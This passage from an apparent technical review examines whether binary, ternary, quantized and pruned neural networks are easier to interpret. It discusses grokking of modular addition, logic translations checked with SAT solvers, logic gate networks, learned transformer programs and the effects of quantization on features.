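Such an algorithm needs only two neurons. Suppose the embedding stores each number in one residual channel, and the attention heads add the two numbers to get x = 150. One neuron computes ReLU(x − 112) = 38 and the other computes ReLU(x − 113) = 37. Their difference is 1 when x is at least 113 and 0 otherwise, so subtracting 113 times the difference from x gives the answer, s = 37. If the unembedding gives each candidate c the score 2cs − c², c = s scores highest. Here 37 scores 1,369, while 36 and 38 each score 1,368. The attention and feed-forward weights can all be −1, 0 or +1 if the embedding and unembedding can contain larger numbers.

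Li's networks had the same dimensions as Nanda and colleagues' model, with 128 residual channels, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Every layer used BitNet's binary or ternary weights except the embedding and unembedding, which stayed in full precision. Li trained the networks for 10,000 epochs with the straight-through estimator, using the original model's learning rate and weight decay. Li also had to add a normalization step before the unembedding.

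Both types of network grokked with weight decay and failed to grok without it, as full-precision networks do. The binary networks needed far fewer epochs and overfitted less at the start. A few Fourier frequencies dominated their embeddings, and their attention scores, neuron activations and output scores were periodic. Li does not say whether these were the frequencies Nanda and colleagues found, but a match would mean little. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant modulo 113 preserves addition and only reorders the frequencies, so no particular set is special to the task.

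| | Full precision (Nanda and colleagues) | Binary (Li) | Ternary (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training epochs | 40,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss on unseen pairs | 0.00000024 | about 0.01 | about 0.03 |
| Groks without weight decay | no | no | no |
| Noise around the main frequencies | least | most | in between |

A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the correct answer, and 0.03 to about 97%, so the discrete networks learned the task. Compared with a full-precision model, the binary model had more of its signal outside the main frequencies, and single-frequency formulas explained its neurons less well. The ternary model was closer to full precision in both respects, although its loss was no better than the binary model's. Li concluded that discrete networks learn a similar Fourier-based algorithm and that, if anything, the noise makes them harder to interpret.

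### What the experiment leaves open

The most important limitation is that the embedding and unembedding matrices stayed in full precision. They contain only about 29,000 of the network's roughly 226,000 weights (13%), but the clock algorithm stores its sines and cosines in them, so the discrete layers only had to combine waves that these matrices supplied. Li tried to make these matrices binary too but could not get the networks to train, so it is unknown whether a fully discrete network would also use Fourier waves.

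The continuous matrices may also explain why weight decay mattered. Under BitNet's formulas, shrinking all of a layer's latent weights by the same factor leaves its binary or ternary values unchanged. Weight decay can still affect the discrete layers indirectly, because smaller latent weights change sign more easily. It can also shrink any scale factor those layers use. But it acts directly on the embedding and unembedding, as in an ordinary network. Applying weight decay to one part of the network at a time could show which part drives the grokking.

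Li acknowledges that the evidence does not settle which algorithm the networks learned. A network using either the clock or the pizza algorithm should have circular embeddings and neurons dominated by one frequency. Zhong and colleagues distinguish the two by checking whether the correct answer's score depends on a − b, which Li does not report. Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons with formulas and removed frequencies, but Li reports neither test. The study therefore shows that Fourier frequencies are prominent in these networks, but not how much of the networks' performance a Fourier-based explanation accounts for.

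The noise is also hard to interpret. Some of it appears in the embedding matrix, which Li did not binarize, so rounding cannot have caused that part directly. Nanda and colleagues found that their embedding became more concentrated in a few frequencies as the network lost its memorized answers, mostly after epoch 9,400. Li's binary networks grokked sooner, but longer training might still have reduced their noise. The measurement also assumes sine waves. A neuron that followed another regular pattern, such as a square wave, would look noisy when fitted with a single-frequency formula, even if a different formula described it exactly.

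Modular addition also suits Fourier methods unusually well because the numbers form a cycle. Li tested only this task and used only the most basic straight-through training. Li recommends trying other toy problems and the more elaborate existing methods for binary networks.

### What is possible and what training favours

Li also gives a general argument that discrete networks are unlikely to learn better algorithms than full-precision ones. A full-precision network can copy any binary or ternary network by using the same weights, whereas a discrete network cannot copy every full-precision one.

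The premise is correct, but it concerns which algorithms a network can represent, and training selects only one of them. A restriction can rule out the solution that training would otherwise have found and so lead to a different one, even though the unrestricted network could have represented both. Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with ordinary attention tended towards the clock and those with constant attention towards the pizza, even though ordinary attention can imitate constant attention. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that the clock and the pizza share one underlying algorithm, this difference is smaller than it first seemed. Weight decay is another example, and it does not depend on that dispute. It leaves the set of representable algorithms unchanged but determines whether a network generalizes or only memorizes.

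The two-neuron algorithm has the same implication. Both Li's ternary networks and the full-precision ones could have represented something close to it, but the reported models instead show the periodic structure of a Fourier-based solution. The training process evidently prevented them from learning the simpler algorithm, so the experiment is better evidence about training than Li's argument from representation is.

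Li also argues that binary and ternary networks are unlikely to learn a fundamentally different discrete algorithm, because their training still follows gradients. This is plausible for networks trained with the straight-through estimator, which adjusts continuous latent weights. The argument also fits the only available result, but that result covers one task and cannot show that the pattern is general.

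*Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) estimates how compressible the weight matrices of binary networks are during training, and presents its results as support for the idea that learning is a form of compression. But compressible weights need not contain a plain discrete algorithm. The clock algorithm has a very short description, yet finding it took detailed Fourier analysis.

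In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) made a transformer discrete in a different way. Their Discrete Transformer uses sampling at a gradually falling temperature, which turns soft mixtures of options into definite choices. They then extracted human-readable programs from trained models using hypothesis tests and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Transformers can therefore learn algorithms that people can write out as code, but this whole architecture was designed for that purpose.

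### Natively ternary language models

Li suggested checking whether binary and ternary language models contain induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. There also appears to be no published study that traces a circuit or trains a sparse autoencoder in a language model trained from scratch with binary or ternary weights. BitNet b1.58 2B4T, the two-billion-parameter ternary model from Ma and colleagues, has been openly available since 2025.

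The nearest evidence on superposition comes from much smaller networks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Toy models of superposition: what about BitNets?*, repeats experiments from *Toy Models of Superposition* with BitNet-style layers, storing 20 features in five neurons and 400 features in 30. The BitNet versions superposed features much as ordinary networks did. When each feature was active on about 3% of inputs, they stored a similar number of features with somewhat less overlap, and tended to arrange features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The post describes this as too little work to support strong conclusions.

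Divinci AI's *When the Circuit Dissolves*, a company blog post updated in April 2026, examines BitNet b1.58 2B4T itself, but only its weights. It splits each weight matrix into independent directions and measures how much of the matrix's variance the 64 strongest contain. The average for BitNet was 11%, compared with a reported 85% or so for 16-bit models. The post puts the figure for random matrices at about 9% and concludes that BitNet's weights lack the structure of ordinary ones.

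This conclusion is weak. The post's 9% comes from a matrix with 128 columns, which has at most 128 directions, so the strongest 64 must contain at least half the variance, not 9%. The figure would be about 6% for a random matrix the size of BitNet's feed-forward layers (2,560 by 6,912), which puts BitNet's 11% well above chance. Divinci AI later found values between 6.5% and 10.8% in three models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, so the effect, if real, is not specific to ternary weights. The company had also not yet run its activation tests on BitNet. A weight matrix can spread its variance over many directions and still contain readable neurons, because a neuron's meaning depends on when it is active and what it affects.

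A comparison between BitNet b1.58 2B4T and an ordinary language model would have to account for differences in activation function as well as weight format. BitNet uses squared ReLU in its feed-forward layers, where many current models use a smoother function called SwiGLU. Squared ReLU outputs zero whenever a neuron's input is negative, while SwiGLU usually leaves a small activation. BitNet's neurons might therefore look more selective than an ordinary model's for a reason unrelated to their ternary weights.

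## When can a discrete network be turned into rules a person can read?

Ternary language models have discrete weights, but their activations still take many values. If a network has discrete weights and its activations take only two values, each neuron computes a yes-or-no output from yes-or-no inputs, so a program can translate the whole network into logic exactly. This exactness is the strongest argument for discrete networks, but it helps computers more than people, who can follow only short rules with meaningful inputs. A computer can prove facts about a network using a formula with five million clauses.

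### A single neuron as a rule

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1. If x₃ is 0, the condition becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, which means "x₁ or x₂". If x₃ is 1, the other two inputs must add up to 2, which means "x₁ and x₂". So the neuron outputs 1 when at least two of the statements "x₁ is on", "x₂ is on" and "x₃ is off" are true.

A neuron can be translated into an exact rule even when its weights aren't whole numbers. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron with weights of 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and a threshold of 0.52, which follows the same rule on all eight possible inputs. The exact translation depends on the activations having only two values, though coarse weights help keep it small.

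A neuron that can be described in one short sentence can still require an enormous number of IF-THEN rules. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, all with weight +1, and a threshold of 51. It turns on exactly when at least 51 of its inputs are on. Writing this as separate IF-THEN rules takes about 10²⁹ rules, one for each set of 51 inputs, because any 51 inputs are enough to turn the neuron on and 50 are not.

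A decision diagram is far smaller than the list of rules. It tests one input at a time and merges paths when the remaining inputs would affect the output in the same way. For this neuron, it only has to track how many inputs have been on and how many off, and it can stop once it reaches 51 on or 50 off, so it needs 51 × 50 = 2,550 decision points. A computer can handle that many easily, but a person would much rather read the sentence.

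A person also has to understand a rule's inputs to understand the rule. In the first layer these might be pixels or answers on a form, but in later layers they are other neurons. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), every unit of a feed-forward layer has the form "A and B" or "A and not B", so the rule that combines the inputs is explicit. But A and B are mostly polysemantic directions, and only a small subset can be read directly.

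### Asking a solver exact questions

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translated entire networks in which both weights and activations are −1 or +1. Such networks still contain some real numbers, because a step called batch normalization rescales each neuron's sum by learned constants. These constants disappear in the translation. In one of their examples, a neuron outputs +1 when

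0.06 × (x₁ − x₂ − 0.4) + 0.1 ≥ 0,

which simplifies to x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27. The difference x₁ − x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, so the neuron outputs −1 in just one case, when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is +1. The rule is therefore "x₁ is on or x₂ is off". In general, every neuron becomes a statement that at least D of a list of conditions hold. A weight of +1 contributes the condition that an input is on, and a weight of −1 the condition that it is off.

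The next step expresses the counting in plain logic. At least j of the first i conditions hold if at least j of the first i − 1 hold, or if at least j − 1 of them hold and condition i holds too. Repeating this for every i and j turns a neuron into a chain of small clauses. A program called a SAT solver then either finds values that make all the clauses true or proves that none exist.

Narodytska and colleagues used a solver to check whether tiny changes to an image could fool a network. They added two requirements to the formula: no pixel may change by more than a set number of brightness levels, and the network must give the wrong label. Any solution is an altered image that fools the network, and a proof that no solution exists shows that no change within that limit can fool it.

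Their network had four hidden layers, with 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons, and recognized 95.7% of ordinary handwritten digits. The formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. With a limit of five minutes per image and one brightness level of change, the solver settled 180 of 200 images, taking 77 seconds on average. They also trained a network on digits with patches of photographs behind them, where its accuracy was 70%. For 200 images that this network had classified correctly, a search that handled the first layer separately from the rest gave these results:

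| Largest change per pixel | Proved safe | Fooling image found | Not settled in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 138 | 53 | 9 |
| 3 levels | 21 | 98 | 81 |
| 5 levels | 4 | 112 | 84 |

The solver proved that 138 images were safe, which testing a sample of attacks could not have done. But these proofs don't explain how the network recognizes a digit. Each one establishes a single fact about a single image, and the formula the solver works on is far too long for anyone to read.

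### Compiling a network into a diagram

A solver starts again with each new question. Shi, Shih and colleagues instead compiled the whole network once into a sentential decision diagram, a more compact relative of the decision diagram described above. Many questions can then be answered in time proportional to the diagram's size, including questions that require counting how many possible images have some property.

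Shi, Shih and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to tell apart two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. The networks had two convolutional layers and a single output neuron. The researchers used smooth activations during training, then replaced them with hard steps and left the weights as real numbers. One network distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy, and its diagram had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

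People can learn about the network by querying that diagram, without reading it. For one image of a 0, a query showed that the network would classify the image as a 0 as long as three particular pixels stayed white, whatever the other 253 pixels were. Shi, Shih and colleagues then filled in the other pixels so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. They concluded that the network had found pixels that separate the training images well, without learning the conceptual difference between the digits. Other queries showed that most pixels could push the output in only one direction, and that some pixels had no effect on it.

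They also compared two networks that had the same design but started training from different random values. Both distinguished 1 from 2 well, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, the minimum number of pixel flips needed to change the network's answer was 11.77 for the first and 3.62 for the second. The second network was more fragile, and it also had a much smaller diagram, with 203 nodes against 1,298 for the first.

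This work gives unusually direct evidence that coarse weights make analysis easier. With arbitrary real weights, the best general bound on the size of the diagram for a neuron with n inputs is proportional to 2^(n/2), which for 256 inputs is 2¹²⁸. With whole-number weights, the bound is proportional to n × W, where W is the sum of the sizes of the weights and the threshold. Shi, Shih and colleagues tested this on single neurons with 256 inputs that distinguished 0 from 1. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision in the weights and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with each added digit, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding therefore made exact analysis possible with little loss of accuracy, though the analysis was done by a computer rather than by a person reading the diagrams.

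### How far exact translation reaches

These demonstrations involved at most 500 hidden neurons, and today's ternary language models are much harder to translate into rules. BitNet b1.58 2B4T has two billion weights, and its 8-bit activations can't be translated directly into yes-or-no terms. Narodytska and colleagues note that their approach could in principle handle weights with any fixed number of bits, but they expect it to scale even less well. Checking whether an answer stays the same under a given number of input flips is also hard in theory. The problem is coNP-complete for Boolean functions in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

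An alternative is to accept an inexact translation. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) replaces every block of a pretrained attention network with a circuit of AND, OR, NOT and implication. According to the paper, a circuit can fit one layer accurately and still fail in a stack, because each circuit receives the errors of the ones before it. The finished circuit imitates the original network on examples the network gets right, and answers the rest using what it learned from other examples. That may make it a better classifier, but it is less faithful as an explanation because it departs from the original on the mistakes someone would want to understand.

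### Networks made of logic gates

A network can also be built from logic directly, rather than translated into it after training. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) trained networks in which every neuron is a logic gate with two inputs. A gate assigns 0 or 1 to each of four input combinations, so there are 16 possible gates. The wiring is random and fixed, training only chooses the gate for each neuron, and the finished network has no weights.

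To make this choice trainable, they let values between 0 and 1 stand for probabilities. For example, "A and B" becomes ab, and "A or B" becomes a + b − ab. During training, each neuron outputs a weighted average of all 16 gates. If a neuron gives 70% of its weight to AND and 30% to OR, and its inputs are 0.8 and 0.5, then AND gives 0.4, OR gives 0.9, and the output is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. After training, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight. On the MNIST handwritten digits, this step changed the accuracy by less than 0.1%.

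| Task | Gates | Accuracy | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-1 (a small logic puzzle) | 144 | 100% | 100% |
| Adult (census data) | 1,280 | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 384,000 | 98.47% | 98.40% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 5,120,000 | 62.14% | 74.3% |

The CIFAR-10 comparison favours the ordinary network, which used finer colour information and extra training techniques. Still, the table shows how quickly the number of gates grows as the inputs become less like a logic puzzle.

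Each gate has a short, exact description. In a four-layer network, even a gate in the last layer depends on at most 2⁴ = 16 input bits, so a table of 65,536 rows describes it completely. But the network classifies an image by counting votes from many such gates. One four-layer CIFAR-10 network had 12,000 gates in its last layer, or 1,200 votes for each of the ten classes. The wiring is also random, so a gate may combine two unrelated pixels.

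Petersen and colleagues were aiming for speed, and their fastest networks classified over a million digits per second on one processor core. To study how the networks worked internally, they only counted the gate types in each layer of a CIFAR-10 network, which doesn't show what any gate detects. AND, OR and their negations were relatively common in the first layer. The middle layers had more gates that simply pass on or invert one input, and the most frequent gates in the last layer tested whether two inputs were equal or different.

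Later versions address some of these limits. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes a successor that learns the connections as well as the gates, which could make it easier to see why two inputs belong together. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding layers to the original design reduces accuracy, and attributes this to the way the design represents the choice of gate. Its alternative representation makes the model four times smaller and needs 8.5 times fewer training steps, with stable accuracy on the harder CIFAR-100 images.

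Readable rules are more plausible when the data consist of a few named measurements. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) train networks of AND, OR and NOT operations that produce IF-THEN rules for tables of medical and industrial data. The columns of such tables are already named, so the first layer of rules uses inputs with a known meaning.

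### Transformers that become programs

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) builds discreteness into a transformer. The model's residual stream stores separate named variables, and each component writes its result to a new one. An attention head reads fixed variables and follows an explicit matching rule, such as "if this token is a, look for a position whose stored value is a". A feed-forward component is a lookup table with two inputs. As in the Discrete Transformer, training gradually sharpens mixtures of options into single choices. A converter then turns the trained model into Python code.

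The simplest example is easy to read. The model receives alternating letters and numbers, ending with a letter, and must output the number that followed that letter earlier. For a1b2b2a, the answer is 1. The first attention head stores, at each position, the token that came before it, so the position of the 1 stores "a". At the final "a", the second head attends to a position that stores "a" and copies the number there. This mechanism is called an induction head. The program made no errors on the test set.

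Programs for harder tasks were longer. Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy token by token, which can make a program look better than it is. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained new programs on the same tasks and counted an answer as correct only if the whole answer was right. The line counts below are for Friedman and colleagues' programs, before and after automatic removal of unneeded code.

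| Task | Tokens correct (Friedman and colleagues) | Lines of code | Lines after pruning | Whole answers correct (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token's occurrences | 100% | 324 | 160 | 100% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 1,503 | 635 | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 1,893 | 713 | 99.79% |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.30% | 9,975 | 892 | 98.60% |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.09% | 5,406 | 733 | 95.75% |
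| Count tokens that are equally frequent | 98.40% | 1,309 | 423 | 97.45% |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 1,880 | 666 | 16.45% |

All of these tasks used inputs of at most 16 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues made the inputs longer and the vocabularies larger, the programs did worse than ordinary transformers, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst case. The programs did better than an ordinary transformer at finding names of people and places in news text, scoring 76.1 against 70.5 on a combined measure of precision and recall.

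Code is easier to inspect than a matrix, but it can still be hard to understand. One sorting program of about 300 lines relied on a collection of rules of thumb. For example, one of its attention heads checked whether the input contained a 1 and, if so, made 1 a more likely answer near the start of the output. A hand-written program can sort such lists with two layers and one attention head, while the best learned program used three layers with eight heads each. In the news program, some of the discrete word categories made sense, such as one that began with "Australia", "France", "Spain" and "England", but another was as mixed as a polysemantic neuron, beginning with "German", "television", "Foreign" and "newspaper".

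Friedman and colleagues used a standard debugger to follow parts of the programs but did not test whether other people could follow them. They acknowledge that the programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive", and that programs for complex tasks are better understood as collections of readable functions than as single readable algorithms.

In work by Lee and colleagues, a counting program answered every test example correctly but failed on an input of seven 4s. Reading the code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but then answered six, because no training example had the answer seven, so it had no label for seven. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

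The ranking program was much harder to understand. It had over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should have answered 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to the final step, which adds up scores using ordinary real-valued weights. Without the program's count of 4s, the correct answer, 3, would have beaten 4 by 15.894 to 15.797. The program correctly counted four 4s, but this count subtracted 8.584 from the score for 3 and only 1.445 from the score for 4. Lee and colleagues could explain this error exactly, but they did not recover the algorithm that the program used to rank tokens.

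Exact checking with a solver was slow even for these small models. For the task of counting equally frequent tokens, the solver took about 100 minutes to check every input of length seven, including a start marker. At length eight, it had not finished after eight hours. There are only 279,936 inputs of that length, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on each of them instead.

Training is a further obstacle, as it was in Li's experiment on modular addition. Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer model to reverse sequences of up to 16 tokens, and it got only about 24% of the tokens right. When they set the attention rules by hand and trained the rest, accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third. A short, general program existed, but training could not find it without that help. The final switch to discrete choices can also destroy a good solution. Lee and colleagues' partly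 trained addition model answered 90.50% of problems correctly while its choices were still soft, but the program extracted from it at that point got all the digits right in only 14.16%.

### Small scores and the people who use them

Doctors have long used discrete weights in scoring systems, which estimate risks by adding and subtracting a few small numbers. In a hypothetical system, a doctor gives a patient two points for being over 60 and one for high blood pressure, subtracts one for regular exercise, and recommends a test if the total is two or more. This system is a single neuron with a hard threshold, whole-number weights, and a weight of zero on everything else about the patient.

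*Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) presents a method for learning such scores from data. Unlike BitNet's training, the method searches directly over whole-number weights, looking for a set that misclassifies few cases and is mostly zeros. The weights must have no common divisor greater than 1, so the method would reduce 2, 4 and −6 to 1, 2 and −3. Ustun and Rudin worked with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital to produce a score that screens for sleep apnea.

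A person can calculate such a score by hand, but that does not guarantee better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and only some participants saw its weights. Its predictions for typical apartments were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

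In the first two experiments, participants also guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, while those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worse than people who saw no weights. On typical apartments, participants followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although following either model exactly would have made their estimates more accurate.

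The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Most surprisingly, in three of the four experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The exception was the experiment in which participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the last experiment, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms essentially eliminated the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

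In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect of size. They asked 1,000 people to work out a model's prediction by hand, or to say how it would change if the input changed slightly. Accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

These participants were members of the public, and researchers with good tools can work with more than eight weights. But a typical neuron in a ternary language model has thousands of nonzero weights, and its inputs have no names. The apartment experiments are also better evidence for small models than for discrete ones, because both versions of the model had rounded weights. The experiments varied how many numbers people saw, and whether they saw them, but not how precise the numbers were.

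## Does compressing a trained network make its units clearer?

Engineers make most of the quantized and pruned models in use by training an ordinary dense network and then compressing it. Compression could make such a network clearer if the precision or connections it removes were obscuring a simpler computation. The evidence so far mostly shows that the compressed network performs the same computation with some added noise, until further compression makes it start to fail.

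### Rounding as added noise

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces the permitted values evenly. With b bits, the step between values is the neuron's largest absolute weight divided by 2^(b−1) − 1, and the method rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of that step. For the neuron with weights 0.9, −0.2, 0.05 and −0.65, the step is 0.9/127 ≈ 0.0071 at 8 bits and 0.9/7 ≈ 0.129 at 4 bits.

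| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Output for inputs 2, 1, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.65 | 1.15 |
| 8-bit | 0.9 | −0.198 | 0.050 | −0.652 | 1.148 |
| 4-bit | 0.9 | −0.257 | 0 | −0.643 | 0.9 |

The 8-bit neuron is almost identical to the original. The 4-bit neuron has lost its weakest connection and its output is about a fifth too low, but it still adds the first input and subtracts the second and fourth. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measured rounding error in Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. The average error was 1.2% of a typical weight at 8 bits and 21% at 4 bits. The errors go in both directions, so many cancel when a neuron adds up thousands of inputs.

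A rounded model should therefore use the same mechanism as the original, only less precisely. If a neuron responds to both city names and dates, its rounded copy should too.

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compares neurons in the first, middle and last layers of six language models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The number of dead neurons, whose activations stay near zero on every input in a dataset, hardly changed. In the first layer of Phi-2, for example, 21.51% of neurons were dead at 16 bits, 21.52% at 8 bits and 21.46% at 4 bits.

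For five of the models, they also estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. They counted a neuron as influential if its estimated contribution exceeded 80% of the highest in its layer.

| Influential neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
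| Qwen-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that small models use extra neurons to compensate for the noise, while in larger models rounding suppresses some of the contributing neurons. Five models are little evidence for this explanation, and Llama-2-7B doesn't fit the pattern. Changes in redundancy were just as inconsistent. At 4 bits, the number of strongly correlated pairs of neurons fell from 907,352 to 781,583 in Phi-2 but rose from 21,644 to 23,315 in Llama-2-7B. None of these counts measures whether a neuron has become easier to describe, and a total can stay the same even if the neurons included in it change.

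### Where rounding breaks the mechanism

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, tested more directly whether a model still relies on the same parts after its weights are rounded. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B recalling facts, such as a country's capital. They rounded its weights with GPTQ, which chooses the rounded values so that each layer's output stays close to the original.

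When the 4-bit model missed a question that the original had got right, the right answer was usually still among its most likely answers. Zhou and colleagues set activations to zero at one layer and token position at a time, and found that the 4-bit model depended on the same layers and positions as the original. The most important position was the last token of the subject's name, in the early layers. Copying the original model's activations into that position made the right answer much more likely, so the 4-bit model's later layers could still use the information.

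This repair did not work on the 2-bit model. More than 30% of the signals that switch its neurons on or off had changed sign. When Zhou and colleagues compared the most active 1% of neurons in the 2-bit model with those in the original, only about 18% of the neurons in each group were also in the other. The right answer fell to a rank in the thousands, and the model mostly produced common tokens such as "the".

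The number of bits at which a model collapses depends on the method. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) reports that earlier methods often gave nearly random output at 2 or 3 bits. Keeping a small share of important weights at 16 bits nearly doubled the 2-bit score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ternary models of Ma and colleagues, which were trained under the restriction from the start, work with even fewer bits, so low precision alone does not cause the collapse.

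If rounding damaged particular circuits, restoring precision there should repair the model. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested this on nine models and 22 tasks in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*. Tasks whose pattern of attention-head activity changed more at 4 bits seemed to lose more accuracy (a correlation of 0.38), but the correlation fell to 0.05 once they controlled for the model and the type of task. They then restored layers to 8 bits, starting with the ones that helped most. Recovering three quarters of the lost accuracy took about half the layers on average, as would be expected if rounding added noise to every layer. Qwen3-8B was the only model in which three layers accounted for nearly all of the loss.

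### Features blur before the model fails

Duan tested how rounding models' weights affects the features that sparse autoencoders find. Duan kept the autoencoders from the original models fixed and ran the same text through the original and rounded models. Duan counted a feature as kept if its activations before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9, and as damaged if the correlation was below 0.5.

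| Bits per weight | Kept, Pythia-70M | Kept, Gemma-2-2B | Damaged, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's features had blurred, but none counted as damaged. Of the quarter of features with the highest peak activation, 92% were kept, compared with 5% of the quarter with the lowest. These percentages depend on the cutoff. At 6 bits, 80% of Pythia's features were kept with a cutoff of 0.8, and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95.

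Duan mainly argues that perplexity can fail to reflect this damage, because Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6% at 7 bits while 19% of its features blurred. The improvement is weak evidence, though, because the unrounded model's perplexity was strangely high, at 459 on short blocks of text and 46 with more context.

Duan's 4-bit results look much worse than those of Zhou and colleagues, probably in part because Duan used cruder rounding, with a single step size for all of a neuron's weights. Hu and Ramachandran found that giving each group of 128 weights its own step size raised the average 4-bit score by 0.095, and that using GPTQ with the same groups added only another 0.020. Duan's figures may therefore overstate the damage in the 4-bit models people use. Also, a fixed autoencoder can't be used to distinguish a feature the model has lost from one it now represents in a slightly different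 direction.

### Matching units to visual concepts

The earliest evidence on pruning comes from image networks and a method called network dissection, which compares each unit with visual concepts. People first label the pixels in a collection of images that belong to each colour, texture, object or scene. The method then finds where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. Finally, it divides the number of pixels that are both active and labelled with a concept by the number that are active, labelled or both.

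Suppose a unit is highly active on 1,000 pixels, 1,500 pixels show dogs, and 500 pixels are in both groups. The unit's score for "dog" is 500/(1,000 + 1,500 − 500) = 0.25. In the pruning study described next, a unit counted as interpretable if its best score exceeded 0.05. An overlap of only 120 pixels would be enough here, even if the other 880 active pixels showed something else, so a polysemantic unit can pass the test.

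Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, applied this test to ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. They repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights and retrained the network, then examined 2,048 units in its final group of layers. They considered three possibilities:

- Pruning might remove clutter and make units clearer.
- It might force the network to squeeze concepts together and make units less clear.
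- It might make no difference until accuracy fell.

The results supported the last possibility in all three training runs. The number of interpretable units held steady until about 17% of the weights remained, then declined along with accuracy.

Individual units were less stable than the total. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. So only a little over half of the original labels still applied.

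*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) also found no significant relationship between the amount of pruning and interpretability, using a different automatic score and another image network, GoogLeNet. But some networks with extremely low accuracy scored highly on interpretability, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the units help the network get the right answer.

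### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Bau retrained their pruned networks using a procedure based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle proposed with Michael Carbin. The hypothesis is that a dense network contains a much smaller subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that could learn the task about as well by itself from the same initial weights. To find it, researchers train the network, remove the smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and repeat. Frankle and Bau reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training instead.

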